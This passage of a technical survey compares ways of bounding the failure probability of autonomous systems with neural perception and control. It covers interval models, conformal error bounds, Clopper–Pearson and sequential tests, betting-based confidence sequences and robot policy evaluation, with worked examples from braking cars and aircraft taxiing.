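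The repair is simple but widens the intervals. For an error that never occurred in a tile's 100 images, the upper limit is 5.9% when 11 intervals share the 5%, and 12.2% when all 11,088 do. The limit grows only with the logarithm of the number of intervals, so sharing the 5% is a smaller problem than the shortage of data in each tile. Halving the tile width in both dimensions leaves each tile with a quarter of the data.

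### What the model gains and loses

A probabilistic model need not count a rare error as a failure. In the left-heading example, counting every misreading as an accident would give a failure probability of 6.7% instead of 1.6%. It can also account for the harmless overestimates in the braking example, because it calculates the probability that a later image will correct the error in time.

In practice, the division into tiles can outweigh this gain. Peper and colleagues also simulated an agent that moves towards a waypoint without knowing exactly where it is. They divided the area into 576 tiles and collected 200 estimates in each. The agent reached the waypoint in every simulated run, which gave a 99% confidence interval of 99.47% to 100% for its success rate. The model checker could guarantee only 58.37%, probably because the model contained many transitions that the real system cannot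 make. It included every real transition, but these made up only about a fifth of the total.

Smaller tiles raise the guaranteed success rate, but by an unpredictable amount. In a small test on the waypoint task, the guaranteed rate was 3.6% with tiles one unit wide, 69.5% at 0.75 units and 99.98% at 0.5 units. In a larger experiment that also used 0.5-unit tiles, the guaranteed rate was only 69% from the farthest starting point, so the small test presumably had an easier starting point or less noise.

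The Mountain Car results are also limited. Peper and colleagues report a guaranteed success rate of 99.91% from two states, but in both the car is only a few steps from the goal and already climbing towards it at or near top speed. They report no such figure for a car starting at the bottom of the valley, which is the hard part of the task. They say the method's main limitation is the size of the models.

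### Errors that come in runs

The assumption that errors depend only on the current bin is a more serious problem. In a Markov model of this kind, a network that has just made an error because of glare is no more likely than usual to make one on the next image.

In the taxiing study, the chance that the system gives up depends heavily on whether image rejections are independent. Păsăreanu and colleagues added a check that rejects images on which TaxiNet is likely to be wrong. It accepted 82.1% of the images, and heading accuracy on those rose from 70% to 76%. When the check rejects an image, the system takes another, and it gives up after ten rejections in a row. If each image has an independent 17.9% chance of rejection, ten in a row will occur about once in 30 million attempts. But the next image, taken a moment later, will look much like the first. If one rejection raises the chance of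 the next to 80%, ten in a row will occur about once in 42 attempts.

*The missing link* identifies a central difficulty in arguing that a perception system is safe: hazards come from sequences of errors, while the network works on single frames. For instance, a network that repeatedly misplaces an oncoming car can get the car's speed wrong and cause a dangerous left turn. The paper proposes a formula that bounds the probability of the sequence using the probabilities of single-frame errors. It uses different formulas for different conditions because rain, for example, can link errors that are otherwise unrelated.

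Another option is to give the model a memory. *PEM* (2023), a model of perception errors for simulated driving tests, makes the chance of detecting an object depend on whether the network detected it a moment earlier, with separate probabilities for each set of external conditions. An interval model could do the same by adding the previous result to its state. This would multiply the number of states by 2 for a yes-or-no detector and by 11 for the error bins of Mountain Car, so each interval would be estimated from less data, a problem that conformal bounds on whole episodes avoid.

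### Variation within a bin

Even without memory effects, an interval for a bin covers only the network's average performance in that bin. Suppose a detector's chance of detecting an obstacle falls from 62% at 30 m to 38% at 40 m. With plenty of data, the interval for a bin from 30 to 40 m narrows to about 50%, which overstates the chance of detection for a car at 39 m.

Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, widen the intervals to allow for this. They first calculate a Clopper–Pearson interval for each bin, dividing δ among all the bins. They then fit a logistic regression, a smooth S-shaped curve, to the detection results from the whole range, and extend each bin's interval at both ends by the amount the curve changes within that bin. In the example, the curve changes by about 24 percentage points, so the interval grows to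 roughly 26% to 74%. A bin 1 m wide at the same distance would add only 2.5 points at each end. Narrower bins therefore need less widening, but they contain less data, so their intervals are wider to begin with.

They tested the method on a car that brakes for a stationary obstacle in CARLA, a driving simulator, using the object detector YOLO11. To measure the detector's performance, they drove towards the obstacle 500 times at a constant 6 m/s, which produced 181,000 data points. They then ran the complete braking system 500 times, starting 50 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s. The car crashed in 330 runs, giving a 95% confidence interval of 62% to 70% for the crash probability. The high crash rate makes this a useful test, because a model that predicts too few crashes is easy to detect.

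The widened model's range contained the whole confidence interval at every bin width tested. Without the widening, the range was correct only for small bins. A model that used plain frequencies, as the taxiing study did, never contained the true value. These results are good evidence that the corrections are necessary, at least for this system.

It is weaker evidence that they are sufficient. The guarantee holds only if the curve varies within each bin at least as much as the detector's real performance does. A smooth curve would miss, for example, a failure that occurs only around 22 m. Cleaveland and colleagues found that a model built directly on the curve and its own confidence intervals gave wrong results for small bins in CARLA, which suggests the curve does not describe YOLO11 very well. They leave the theory behind the assumption about variation within bins to future work.

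The intervals may also be too narrow, because the Clopper–Pearson formula treats the frames as independent trials even though a 5 m bin contains roughly nine successive frames from each of the 500 runs.

### Conditions that change along the way

One set of error frequencies can also hide large differences between conditions. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) separated TaxiNet's images into bright and dark. The network's accuracy for heading was 91.25% in bright light and 53.87% in the dark. They built a model for each condition and defined a scenario as one condition lasting a fixed number of steps, here 20. The table shows the probability of failure over two scenarios for an aircraft with at least a 90% probability of starting on the centreline and heading straight.

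| Lighting | Failure probability |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| One model for all images | 30.7% |

The single model overstates the danger tenfold in bright light and understates it badly in the dark. Most of the 3.0% comes from the starting condition. According to Watson and colleagues, an aircraft that is certain to start on the line and heading straight has a 0.9% probability of failure over two bright scenarios, compared with 22.1% from the worst start. The analysis assigns the remaining 10% of starts to that worst case.

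An operator rarely knows in advance how long each condition will last or in what order they will come. The method's proof rules handle this with an invariant, which is a requirement on where the aircraft is likely to be. For every scenario, the analyst proves that an aircraft starting under the invariant fails with probability at most ε, and that if it doesn't fail, the invariant holds again at the end. The next scenario then starts under the same invariant, so the chance of surviving k scenarios, in any order, is at least (1 − ε)ᵏ, and the failure probability is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

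For bright light alone, the rule works with ε = 1%, which gives a limit of 9.6% over ten scenarios. For any mixture of bright and dark, Watson and colleagues proved the rule with ε = 30.6%, which gives a limit of 52% over two scenarios and 84% over five.

The second case study is a simulated race car driving through straight segments, left turns and right turns. On straight segments alone, the rule proves a failure probability of zero for a track of any length. ε is 13% when right turns are included and 74% when left turns are added too. For four segments, each straight or a right turn, the rule gives an upper bound of 43% on the failure probability, while an exact calculation for four right turns from a good start gives 6.9%. The rule's bound is looser partly because it also covers much worse starts.

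Still, the rule needs data only for each type of segment, and the result covers every track built from those types. Whole-system sampling has no direct equivalent, because an engineer must choose particular tracks, or assign a probability to each, before running any episodes.

These figures, however, are less certain than those of the interval models. Watson and colleagues use observed frequencies without confidence intervals, so their results have no stated confidence level, and they advise taking the error probabilities "with a grain of salt". They also assume that the analyst can list all relevant conditions in advance and has data for each. They leave conditions that change gradually, such as the change from bright to dark at dusk, to future work.

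## Estimating the failure rate from whole-system episodes

Whole-system sampling estimates the failure probability p from the number of failures, k, in n independent episodes run under the same conditions. It does not require an error bound for the network, a division of the state space or equations for the car. The count k follows a binomial distribution with parameters n and p, regardless of the network's size or how strongly its errors in successive frames depend on each other. If the episodes come from a simulator, p is the failure probability of the simulated car.

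### The exact bound

The probability of at most k failures in n episodes is

P(K ≤ k; p) = Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j = 0, …, k

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j episodes fail. This probability falls as p rises. The one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound, U, is the value of p at which it equals δ.

The bound has the promised confidence whatever the true value of p. It falls below p only if the number of failures is so low that the probability of seeing that many or fewer is less than δ. Let k* be the highest such number. The bound is then wrong exactly when the engineer sees k* or fewer failures, which by definition has probability less than δ. Because failures come in whole numbers, the probability of a wrong bound is usually somewhat smaller than δ.

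Nobody has to solve the equation by trial and error, because U is also a quantile of a beta distribution:

U = B(1 − δ; k + 1, n − k)

Here B(q; a, b) is the value that a beta-distributed quantity with parameters a and b stays below with probability q. Most spreadsheets can compute it with their inverse beta function. The beta distribution appears because binomial probabilities can be written as beta probabilities. If we draw n numbers uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the count below p has the same binomial distribution as the number of failures. That count is at most k exactly when the (k + 1)th smallest number is at least p, and that number has a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k.

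For the braking car, with 1 collision in 1,000 episodes, the equation is

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ + 1000 p (1 − p)⁹⁹⁹ = 0.05

The solution is p = 0.4735%. At that failure probability, the chance of no collisions is 0.87% and the chance of exactly one is 4.13%, which add up to 5%.

With no failures, the equation shrinks to (1 − p)ⁿ = δ, so U = 1 − δ^(1/n). Solving for n instead gives the zero-failure rule, the number of clean episodes needed to show that the failure probability is no higher than p:

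n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p)

For p = 2% and 95% confidence, this is 148.3, so the engineer needs 149 clean episodes. When p is small, n is close to 3/p, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p. A thousand clean episodes would have given the braking car a bound of 0.30%, so its one collision raised the bound by more than half.

### Two simpler formulas

Several statistical model checkers use the Okamoto bound, a special case of Hoeffding's inequality. It states that the observed failure rate falls short of p by ε or more with probability at most e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ gives

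p ≤ k/n + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

The bound is valid but very loose for reliable systems. For the braking car, it is 0.1% + 3.87% = 3.97%, more than eight times the exact bound. The added term depends only on n and δ, so it has to be large enough for a system that fails half the time, whose failure count varies most. The count varies far less when failures are rare, but the added term stays the same.

Budde and colleagues compare how many runs different methods need to estimate a probability p to within one percentage point at 95% confidence. The Okamoto bound requires 18,445 runs, while Clopper–Pearson requires at most 9,701, about half as many. Clopper–Pearson needs the most runs near p = 50%, and the gap is much wider near zero. To show that p is below 2%, an engineer needs 3,745 episodes without a failure using the Okamoto bound, but only 149 using Clopper–Pearson.

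The normal approximation errs in the other direction. It treats the count as bell-shaped and estimates its spread from the data:

p ≤ k/n + 1.645 √((k/n)(1 − k/n) / n)

For 1 collision in 1,000 episodes, the normal formula gives a bound of 0.26%, which is lower than the exact (Clopper–Pearson) bound for no collisions at all. Suppose the car's true failure probability is 0.3%. It will have at most one collision in 1,000 episodes about 20% of the time, and in each of those cases the normal formula's bound is below the true value. Its 95% bound is therefore correct only about 80% of the time. The Clopper–Pearson bound is too low only when there are no collisions, which happens just under 5% of the time.

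The formula fails near zero for two reasons. The distribution of a small count has a long tail on the high side, so a bell curve fits it poorly. Also, an unluckily low count lowers both the estimated rate and the estimated spread, so the safety margin shrinks when the estimated rate is already too low.

### Why early looks break the bound

All of these bounds assume that the engineer fixed n in advance. In practice, people watch the data come in and may be tempted to stop when the results look good.

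Suppose an engineer plans 149 episodes to show that p is below 2%, and one of them ends in a collision. The bound is now 3.1%. The obvious response is to keep driving until it drops below 2%, which happens at 236 episodes if there are no more collisions. With two collisions in total it takes 313 episodes, and with three it takes 386. Each of these bounds would be correct if the engineer had chosen that number of episodes at the start. But an engineer who keeps going gets several chances to pass. If the true failure probability is exactly 2%, the chance of a false pass grows as follows:

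| Engineer is willing to go up to | Chance of a false pass |
|---|---|
| 149 episodes | 4.9% |
| 236 episodes | 7.5% |
| 313 episodes | 9.3% |
| 386 episodes | 10.7% |

The chance of a false pass keeps rising with more episodes. The law of the iterated logarithm, a result about how far random sums stray from their average, implies that an engineer who keeps running episodes indefinitely is certain to get a false pass eventually.

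The mistake is common in software. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) traces it to flawed correctness proofs, which rely on each interval being correct with the stated probability at its own sample size but do not account for the fact that the decision to stop depends on the data. Budde and colleagues surveyed ten tools that choose the number of runs to reach a requested precision, and found that only two used a sound method by default. UPPAAL SMC, for example, makes the mistake by recomputing the Clopper–Pearson interval as runs accumulate and stopping when it is narrow enough.

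The simplest remedy is to plan the looks in advance and divide δ among them. With ten looks, each bound needs 99.5% confidence, and by the union bound all ten are then correct with 95% confidence. The 2% claim then requires 263 clean episodes instead of 149. Budde and colleagues also describe a two-step method, which uses part of δ for a rough estimate, then calculates from that estimate how many more runs are needed.

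### Wald's sequential test

In 1945 the statistician Abraham Wald published a test designed for data that arrive one at a time, the sequential probability ratio test. The engineer names two failure probabilities, one clearly acceptable and one clearly unacceptable. Here they are p₀ = 0.5% and p₁ = 2%. After every episode, the engineer calculates how much more probable the results so far would be under p₀ than under p₁:

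L = (p₀/p₁)ᵏ × ((1 − p₀)/(1 − p₁))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

A clean episode multiplies L by 0.995/0.98, or about 1.0153, and a failure multiplies it by 0.005/0.02, or 0.25. The engineer accepts the system if L reaches an upper threshold A, rejects it if L falls to a lower threshold B, and otherwise runs another episode.

The thresholds follow from the permitted error rates. Consider every sequence of results that ends in acceptance. Each is at least A times as probable under p₀ as under p₁, because L has reached A. Adding up all these sequences gives

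P(accept; p₀) ≥ A × P(accept; p₁)

If a good system should pass with probability 95% and a bad one with probability 5%, A should be 0.95/0.05 = 19. The same argument for rejection gives B = 0.05/0.95 = 1/19. Strictly, the inequality limits wrong acceptances to 1/19, or 5.3%. Raising A to 20 lowers the limit to 5%.

In logarithms, acceptance requires a total of ln 19 = 2.944. Each clean episode adds 0.01519, so a system without failures is accepted after 194 episodes. A failure subtracts ln 4 = 1.386, which takes about 91 more clean episodes to make up. Rejection can come much sooner, because three failures within the first 82 episodes are enough.

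The zero-failure plan needs only 149 episodes, but it rejects a car after a single failure. A car that fails in 0.5% of episodes has a 53% chance of being rejected. The smallest fixed plan that keeps both error rates at 5% requires 523 episodes and permits up to five failures.

| Plan | Episodes | Passes if p = 0.5% | Passes if p = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, no failures allowed | 149 | 47% | 4.9% |
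| Fixed, up to 5 failures | 523 | 95% | 5.0% |
| Wald's test | about 320 on average if p = 0.5%, 210 if p = 2% | about 95% | about 5% |

The averages come from Wald's approximation, which ignores how far L overshoots a threshold. The test takes longest on systems whose failure probability lies between the two values. At p = 1%, it needs more than 400 episodes on average and can return either verdict. Budde and colleagues consider the test sound only if the engineer accepts either verdict in this range.

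### Bounds that hold at every stopping time

Wald's test decides between two chosen values of p, but an engineer often wants a bound on p that can be read at any time during testing. A confidence sequence gives one bound for each number of episodes, and all of these bounds are correct at once with probability at least 1 − δ. The engineer can therefore stop for any reason, including a good-looking result or an exhausted budget, without weakening the guarantee.

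*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper on testing explanations of neural networks, allots the nth look an error of δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²), where δ is the total permitted error. These shares add up to δ even over infinitely many looks, so Hoeffding intervals with error δₙ are valid at every n simultaneously. However, after 1,000 episodes the interval extends 9.5 percentage points on either side of the observed rate, which is too wide to be useful for rare failures.

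A better construction uses betting. A gambler starts with one unit of money and bets, before each episode, that it will be clean. The odds are fair if the failure probability is m. With a stake λ, a clean episode multiplies the gambler's capital by 1 + λm, and a failure multiplies it by 1 − λ(1 − m). The average factor is 1 + λ(m − p). If p is m or higher, this is at most 1, so the gambler cannot expect to make money, whatever the stakes.

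Ville's inequality, from 1939, then implies that the probability that the capital ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. This is because a gambler who stops as soon as the capital reaches 1/δ still has an expected capital of at most 1, so the probability of stopping, multiplied by 1/δ, cannot exceed 1. If the capital reaches 20, which is 1/δ for δ = 0.05, the engineer can conclude with 95% confidence that p is below m, no matter when this happens.

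The earlier tests are different ways of betting. For m = 2%, the zero-failure rule uses the largest possible stake, 1/0.98. Each clean episode then multiplies the capital by 1/0.98, so the capital reaches 20 after 149 clean episodes, but a single failure loses everything. Wald's test uses a stake of 0.765, which multiplies the capital by 1.0153 after a clean episode and by 0.25 after a failure. The gambler then needs 198 clean episodes to reach 20, but can recover from a failure.

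To get a bound on p, the engineer runs a separate bet for every value of m and rules out each value whose bet has reached 20. The highest value that remains is the bound. Nobody knows the best stake in advance, so it is common to spread the starting money over many assumed failure rates. If the engineer of the braking car spreads it according to a beta(1, 200) distribution, whose mean is about 0.5%, then 1 collision in 1,000 episodes gives a bound of 0.69%. The fixed-sample bound was 0.47%, so being free to stop at any time raises the bound by nearly half in this case.

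*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) uses a betting sequence of this kind to test control policies that developers trained in simulation before moving them to a real system. A policy is the rule, here a neural network, that chooses a system's actions. The guarantee holds under any rule for when to stop testing, but the developers must fix the policy before testing and never train it on the test episodes. Otherwise the episodes would no longer be independent draws with the same failure probability.

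### Acceptance tests for reinforcement learning

The bounds suit buyers who cannot look inside a product. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) presents an acceptance test for policies trained by reinforcement learning, meaning by trial and error with rewards. It assumes that a vendor supplies the policy as a sealed program or an online service, so the buyer can only send observations and receive actions.

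An episode counts as a failure if the policy misses its goal or exceeds a set safety budget. Counting the two separately can mislead. For example, one policy for a simulated four-legged robot failed its task in only 1.5% of episodes but exceeded the safety budget in 99.8%. Conversely, a robot that stops immediately rarely breaks a safety rule but misses its goal.

GS and colleagues tested four training algorithms on three simulated robots, with 10,000 episodes for every combination of policy and noise setting. A policy passed if its Clopper–Pearson bound was at most 5%. They used 90% confidence but shared the permitted error among the nine noise settings in each test, so each single bound had about 98.9% confidence. Without noise, only 2 of the 12 policies passed. Both came from TRPO-Lagrangian, an algorithm that penalises safety violations during training:

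| Robot | Observed failures | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged | 0.81% | 1.04% | Pass |
| Point-shaped | 2.87% | 3.28% | Pass |
| Car | 4.60% | 5.10% | Fail |

The car would have passed with a plain 90% bound, at about 4.9%, so the correction changed its result. The correction seems justified, because the buyer wants a whole region of noise levels in which the policy is safe, and the chance of at least one mistake grows over nine separate bounds. The results apply to 12 particular networks, each from one training run, and are weak evidence about the algorithms in general.

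Random disturbances to the point-shaped robot's actions, at up to 10% of their range, left its failure rate near 3%, but Gaussian noise in its observations, at 5% of the range, raised the rate to 38.9%. A bound from noise-free episodes would have been correct for noise-free conditions but a poor guide to how often a robot with noisy sensors fails.

The same experiments also show that Hoeffding's inequality can give a weak bound. GS and colleagues used it to find a lower bound on the average reward, because reward is a number rather than a pass or fail. One policy on the point-shaped robot had an average reward of 26.45, but the lower bound on that average after 10,000 episodes was −273.5. The bound was so low because the inequality allows for every reward in the permitted range, which was apparently about 20,000 units wide.

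Far fewer than 10,000 episodes can be enough to show that a failure rate is below 5%. GS and colleagues calculate that, for 90% confidence, a buyer needs 45 episodes if none fails, 77 if one fails, 105 if two fail and 306 if ten fail. But a policy with a true failure rate of 2.87%, like that of the point-shaped robot, has only a 27% chance of completing 45 episodes without a failure. A larger sample that allows some failures gives an acceptable policy a fair chance to pass.

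### Sequential tests on real robots

Every episode on a physical robot takes staff time, including the time to reset the scene afterwards. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) reports that laboratories usually judge a policy on 20 to 30 trials. Even 30 trials without a failure would show only that the failure probability is below 9.5%, at 95% confidence.

Most sequential work in robotics therefore aims only to find out which of two policies succeeds more often. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) confirmed that checking results early is a problem here too. When they applied Barnard's test, a standard fixed-sample comparison of two success rates, after every simulated trial, false positives exceeded the permitted rate. Their method, STEP, requires a maximum number of trials to be set in advance and spreads the permitted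 error evenly over them. An optimiser then works out which combinations of successes justify stopping at each point.

In a towel-folding task, one policy succeeded in 56% of 50 trials and the other in 92%. STEP needed 19 to 23 trials of each to tell them apart, depending on the maximum number of trials chosen. It could not separate two policies that placed a carrot on a plate in 68% and 76% of trials, even with 100 trials of each. STEP's fixed maximum is an advantage over betting methods, which reserve part of the permitted error for trials that will never take place. In a simulated block-stacking task with success rates of 0% and 3%, STEP needed 225 trials per policy to reach a decision, while a betting method needed 329.

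Betting methods can handle more kinds of data, though. In *Beyond Binary Success*, Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026) score each trial between 0 and 1, for instance by the share of subtasks completed, and bet on the difference between two policies' scores. In their reanalysis of a 500-trial study of five tasks on real robots, STEP would have needed 376 trials with pass-or-fail results, while the betting method would have needed 286 with partial credit. Pass-or-fail scoring counts a policy that completes most of a task as a failure, the same as one that never moves, so partial credit provides more information per trial.

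Badithela and colleagues extended the betting method to rankings of many policies, using more than 7,000 trials of over 20 policies. Whenever their procedure settles one comparison, it transfers that comparison's share of the permitted error to the others. This cut the number of trials by up to half compared with keeping each comparison's share fixed. The results also show that some leaderboards rank policies more finely than their data justify. After 5,106 trials of seven policies, the procedure could not distinguish among the best five, whose average scores ranged from 40% to 46%. The public leaderboard's scoring methods ranked all seven from the same trials, and the order changed as more data came in.

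These savings do not carry over to claims that failures are rare. Any test that accepts a system after n clean episodes will also accept a system with a 2% failure probability at least 0.98ⁿ of the time. To keep this below 5%, n must be at least 149, whatever the stopping rule. A sequential test can reject a bad system quickly and accept a good one despite an occasional failure, but it cannot accept a perfect system sooner than the zero-failure rule.

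### Measuring the margin instead of counting failures

A pass-or-fail count treats a car that stops 5 cm from the obstacle the same as one that stops 1.5 m away. Margin-based methods record a number for each episode, such as the smallest distance to the obstacle. A positive margin means the episode was safe, and a negative one means it violated the requirement. Researchers often call this number the robustness value and calculate it from a requirement written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions over time, such as "reach the dock within 10 seconds and never touch the wall".

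The Clopper–Pearson bound applies to margins with almost no change. Suppose none of 1,000 episodes ends in a collision and the smallest margin is 0.4 m. If a failure is any episode with a margin below 0.4 m, there were no failures, so with 95% confidence at least 99.7% of new episodes will keep a margin of 0.4 m or more. The bound holds even though the engineer picks the threshold after seeing the data, because the share of new episodes below the smallest of n margins follows the same beta distribution as before. This claim is stronger than "no collision" and needs no more episodes.

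Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, summarise the margins with risk measures borrowed from finance, treating a small or negative margin as a loss. Value-at-risk is the level that losses exceed with only a small, chosen probability, and conditional value-at-risk is the average of the losses above that level. They calculate an upper bound on the risk from sampled episodes, which lets them compare controllers that have all avoided failure. They applied the method to a small racing car and an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline, both with neural controllers. They also bound how much the risk can grow when the real system's trajectories differ from the model's, so a controller with a large margin in simulation can tolerate some modelling error.

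Margins can also show where a system is safe. *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference* (Fan, Qin and colleagues, 2020) trains a simple model to predict the margin from the conditions of an episode, such as starting speed or sensor error. Conformal prediction then puts an interval around the predictions. The method labels a region of conditions safe if the interval lies entirely above zero throughout the region, and unsafe if it lies entirely below. If the interval includes zero, the method splits the region and fits a new model to each part. With few episodes the method still gives the chosen level of guarantee, but the intervals are wide and more regions remain undecided. As with the regional error bounds, the guarantee holds only on average, so a region labelled safe can still contain conditions that lead to failure.

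Some requirements concern the whole distribution of a quantity rather than its worst values. In *Probabilistic Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Wang, Zarei and colleagues (2021) asked whether a neural network could replace a slower, optimisation-based controller that keeps a car in its lane. They measured how long the car took to settle in the lane under each controller, and tested whether the probability of settling within t seconds was nearly the same for both controllers at every t. Large enough networks passed, but a small one could differ noticeably from the original controller.

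Fitting a curve to the margins gives an estimate of the collision probability even when the data contain no collisions, but the estimate depends on the curve's shape below the smallest observed margin, where there are no data to check it. The estimate can therefore be very small even when it comes from only a few hundred episodes. For example, a braking car may stop between 1 m and 3 m from the obstacle in every recorded episode and still hit it at full speed if its network fails to detect it.

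## How many episodes each approach needs

The compositional approach needs fewer episodes than whole-system sampling only because its guarantee is marginal, while the guarantee from whole-system sampling carries a confidence level. With α = 1%, conformal prediction can give a finite error bound from 99 calibration episodes. If that bound is within the error tolerance, the engineer can claim that a new episode will be safe with probability at least 99%. Whole-system sampling needs 299 episodes without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure probability is at most 1%.

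### The same guarantee needs the same data

The engineer has only one calibration set, and the true coverage of its bound depends on which episodes it contains. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that, for independent episodes, if the bound is the rth smallest of n scores and there are no ties, this coverage has a beta distribution with parameters r and n + 1 − r, and that ties can only raise the coverage.

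With 99 episodes and α = 1%, the bound is the largest score, so coverage follows a beta distribution with parameters 99 and 1. Coverage falls below 99% only if none of the 99 scores is in the top 1% of the distribution, which has probability 0.99⁹⁹, or 37%. More than a third of calibration sets therefore give a bound that covers less than 99% of new episodes, and about one in twenty give a bound that covers less than 97%.

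For any small α, not just the one in this example, an engineer who uses the minimum number of episodes has a chance of about 1/e, or 37%, of falling short of the target coverage. More episodes make the shortfall smaller but no less likely. With 999 episodes and α = 1%, coverage falls below 99% in 46% of calibration sets, but below 98.4% in only 5%.

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recommends about 1,000 calibration points for most purposes. That is sensible for α = 10%, where coverage has a standard deviation of about one percentage point. For α = 0.1%, 1,000 episodes are barely above the minimum of 999. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (Marques, 2023) shows that the distribution of coverage depends only on α and the number of calibration points, so an engineer can calculate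 the risk that coverage will fall short before recording any episodes.

To be 95% confident that the largest of n scores covers 99% of new episodes, the engineer needs 0.99ⁿ ≤ 5%, so n must be at least 299, as in the zero-failure rule. Whole-system sampling can give the weaker guarantee from 99 episodes if the engineer ranks safety margins instead of errors. A new episode has a smaller margin than all 99 recorded ones with probability at most 1%.

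| Guarantee for 99% of new episodes | Episodes, using the largest error | Episodes, using the smallest safety margin |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 99 | 99 |
| With 95% confidence | 299 | 299 |

The choice of formula can matter more than the choice of approach. Lindemann and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to give a simple correction that turns a marginal guarantee into one with a confidence level. For 99% coverage at 95% confidence, this correction gives an infinite bound with fewer than about 15,000 episodes. A second formula, meant for small miscoverage rates α, needs about 1,700 episodes for a finite bound, and the exact calculation with the beta distribution needs 299.

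### Choosing the level after seeing the data

The beta calculation assumes that the engineer fixes α before running the episodes, so it does not cover an α picked afterwards to fit the number of episodes that exceeded the tolerance. Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, criticise three published safety methods for treating a conformal guarantee as a bound on the failure probability. They also criticise one of the three for setting its level from the data.

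Coppola and Mazo's counterexample has two calibration episodes, each scored 1 if it failed and 0 if it was safe. At a miscoverage level of two-thirds, conformal prediction returns "safe" for the next episode unless both calibration episodes failed, in which case it returns "safe or failed". For a very unreliable system, the promised coverage comes entirely from "safe or failed", which is always correct but uninformative. They conclude that engineers should use a method such as Clopper–Pearson to bound a failure probability.

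The criticism of the reasoning seems right, but the number may not have to change. If the engineer sets the level from the observed count, the conformal formula gives exactly the Clopper–Pearson bound, which has its own proof.

Staying within the conformal argument takes more samples to reach the same bound. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak, 2026) makes the argument valid for every possible count at once by dividing the permitted error, δ, by n + 1. The paper compares this with counting how many fresh samples fall outside a fixed set, using predicted states of an oscillator and a confidence level of 1 − 10⁻⁹. With 1,500 samples, counting bounded the error rate at 2.26% on average and the conformal method at 2.80%. With 15,000, the bounds were 0.73% and 0.84%.

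An engineer who already knows the error tolerance e* does not need conformal prediction. They can count the episodes whose error exceeds e* and apply the Clopper–Pearson formula to the count. Conformal prediction is useful earlier, when the reachability software needs an error bound to start from.

### Why counting failures gives the tighter bound

Suppose the engineer has proved that every episode with errors within e* is safe, and then records both the errors and the outcomes of n closed-loop episodes. Every failure must be among the episodes that exceed e*, so the number of failures cannot be larger than the number of exceedances. The Clopper–Pearson bound rises with the count. At the same confidence level, the bound from failures is therefore never looser than the bound from exceedances:

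failures ⊆ exceedances, so k_fail ≤ k_exceed and U(k_fail) ≤ U(k_exceed)

For the braking car, 8 exceedances in 1,000 episodes give a bound of 1.4%, and 1 collision gives a bound of 0.47%. The two bounds would be equal only if every exceedance ended in a collision. Using a conformal bound η that is within e* does not lower the exceedance bound, because every episode that exceeds e* also exceeds η.

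More data will not close the gap between the two bounds, because as n grows, each approaches the true probability of a different event. If the network's error exceeds 2 m in 0.8% of episodes, the compositional bound will stay at or above 0.8% no matter how many episodes are run, even if the car collides in only 0.1% of them.

Suppose a more accurate network exceeds the tolerance in 0.05% of episodes and causes a collision in 0.01%, and the engineer wants to show that the failure probability is at most 0.1%. Either approach can do this with 2,995 episodes if none of them counts as a failure. The chance of that is 74% for statistical model checking, which counts only collisions, and 22% for the compositional test, which counts every exceedance. To have a similar chance of success, the compositional test would need nearly 17,000 episodes, with up to ten exceedances allowed.

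The argument assumes that the proof is correct, which is the best case for composition. If the car's brakes are weaker than in the model, the bound from exceedances may not hold, but the bound from collisions still holds for the car the engineer tested.

Direct testing could support much stronger claims than those in published case studies. Geng and colleagues, for example, aimed for 95% coverage. A direct claim that the failure probability is at most 5% would take only 59 episodes without a failure. With 2,000 episodes and no failures, the direct bound would be 0.15%.

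### What splitting costs

State-dependent error bounds divide α among regions, which requires many more episodes when the permitted failure probability is small. With seven regions and a total α of 0.1%, each region gets about 0.014%, and even a marginal guarantee needs 6,999 episodes instead of the 999 needed with a single error limit. If the engineer also divides the 5% chance of a wrong bound equally among the regions, the number rises to 34,590, compared with 2,995 for whole-system sampling. These figures assume that every episode visits every region.

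An engineer can avoid this by fixing the regional limits first and then testing them all together on fresh episodes, though this requires a second data set. An episode counts as an exceedance if it breaks any of the limits, so there is only one count and nothing has to be split among the regions. In Geng and colleagues' racing study, the nine-region bounds covered 97.5% of 2,000 test episodes, which means about 50 exceedances. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound for that count is 3.2% at 95% confidence, below the original calibration's 5% target.

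The permitted failure probability can also be split between components. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines proofs, tests and assumptions about separate components of a system. When two contracts must both hold, their permitted failure probabilities add, and their confidence levels multiply if the evidence is independent. To support a total of 0.1% at 95% confidence, an engineer could allow the perception system and the brakes 0.05% each. Each would then need about 7,350 tests without a failure.

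One weak component can also limit the guarantee for the whole system. In their braking study, Vin and colleagues assume that full braking slows the car as required with probability at least 99%. A bound that adds up the components' failure probabilities therefore cannot fall below 1%, however good the perception system is.

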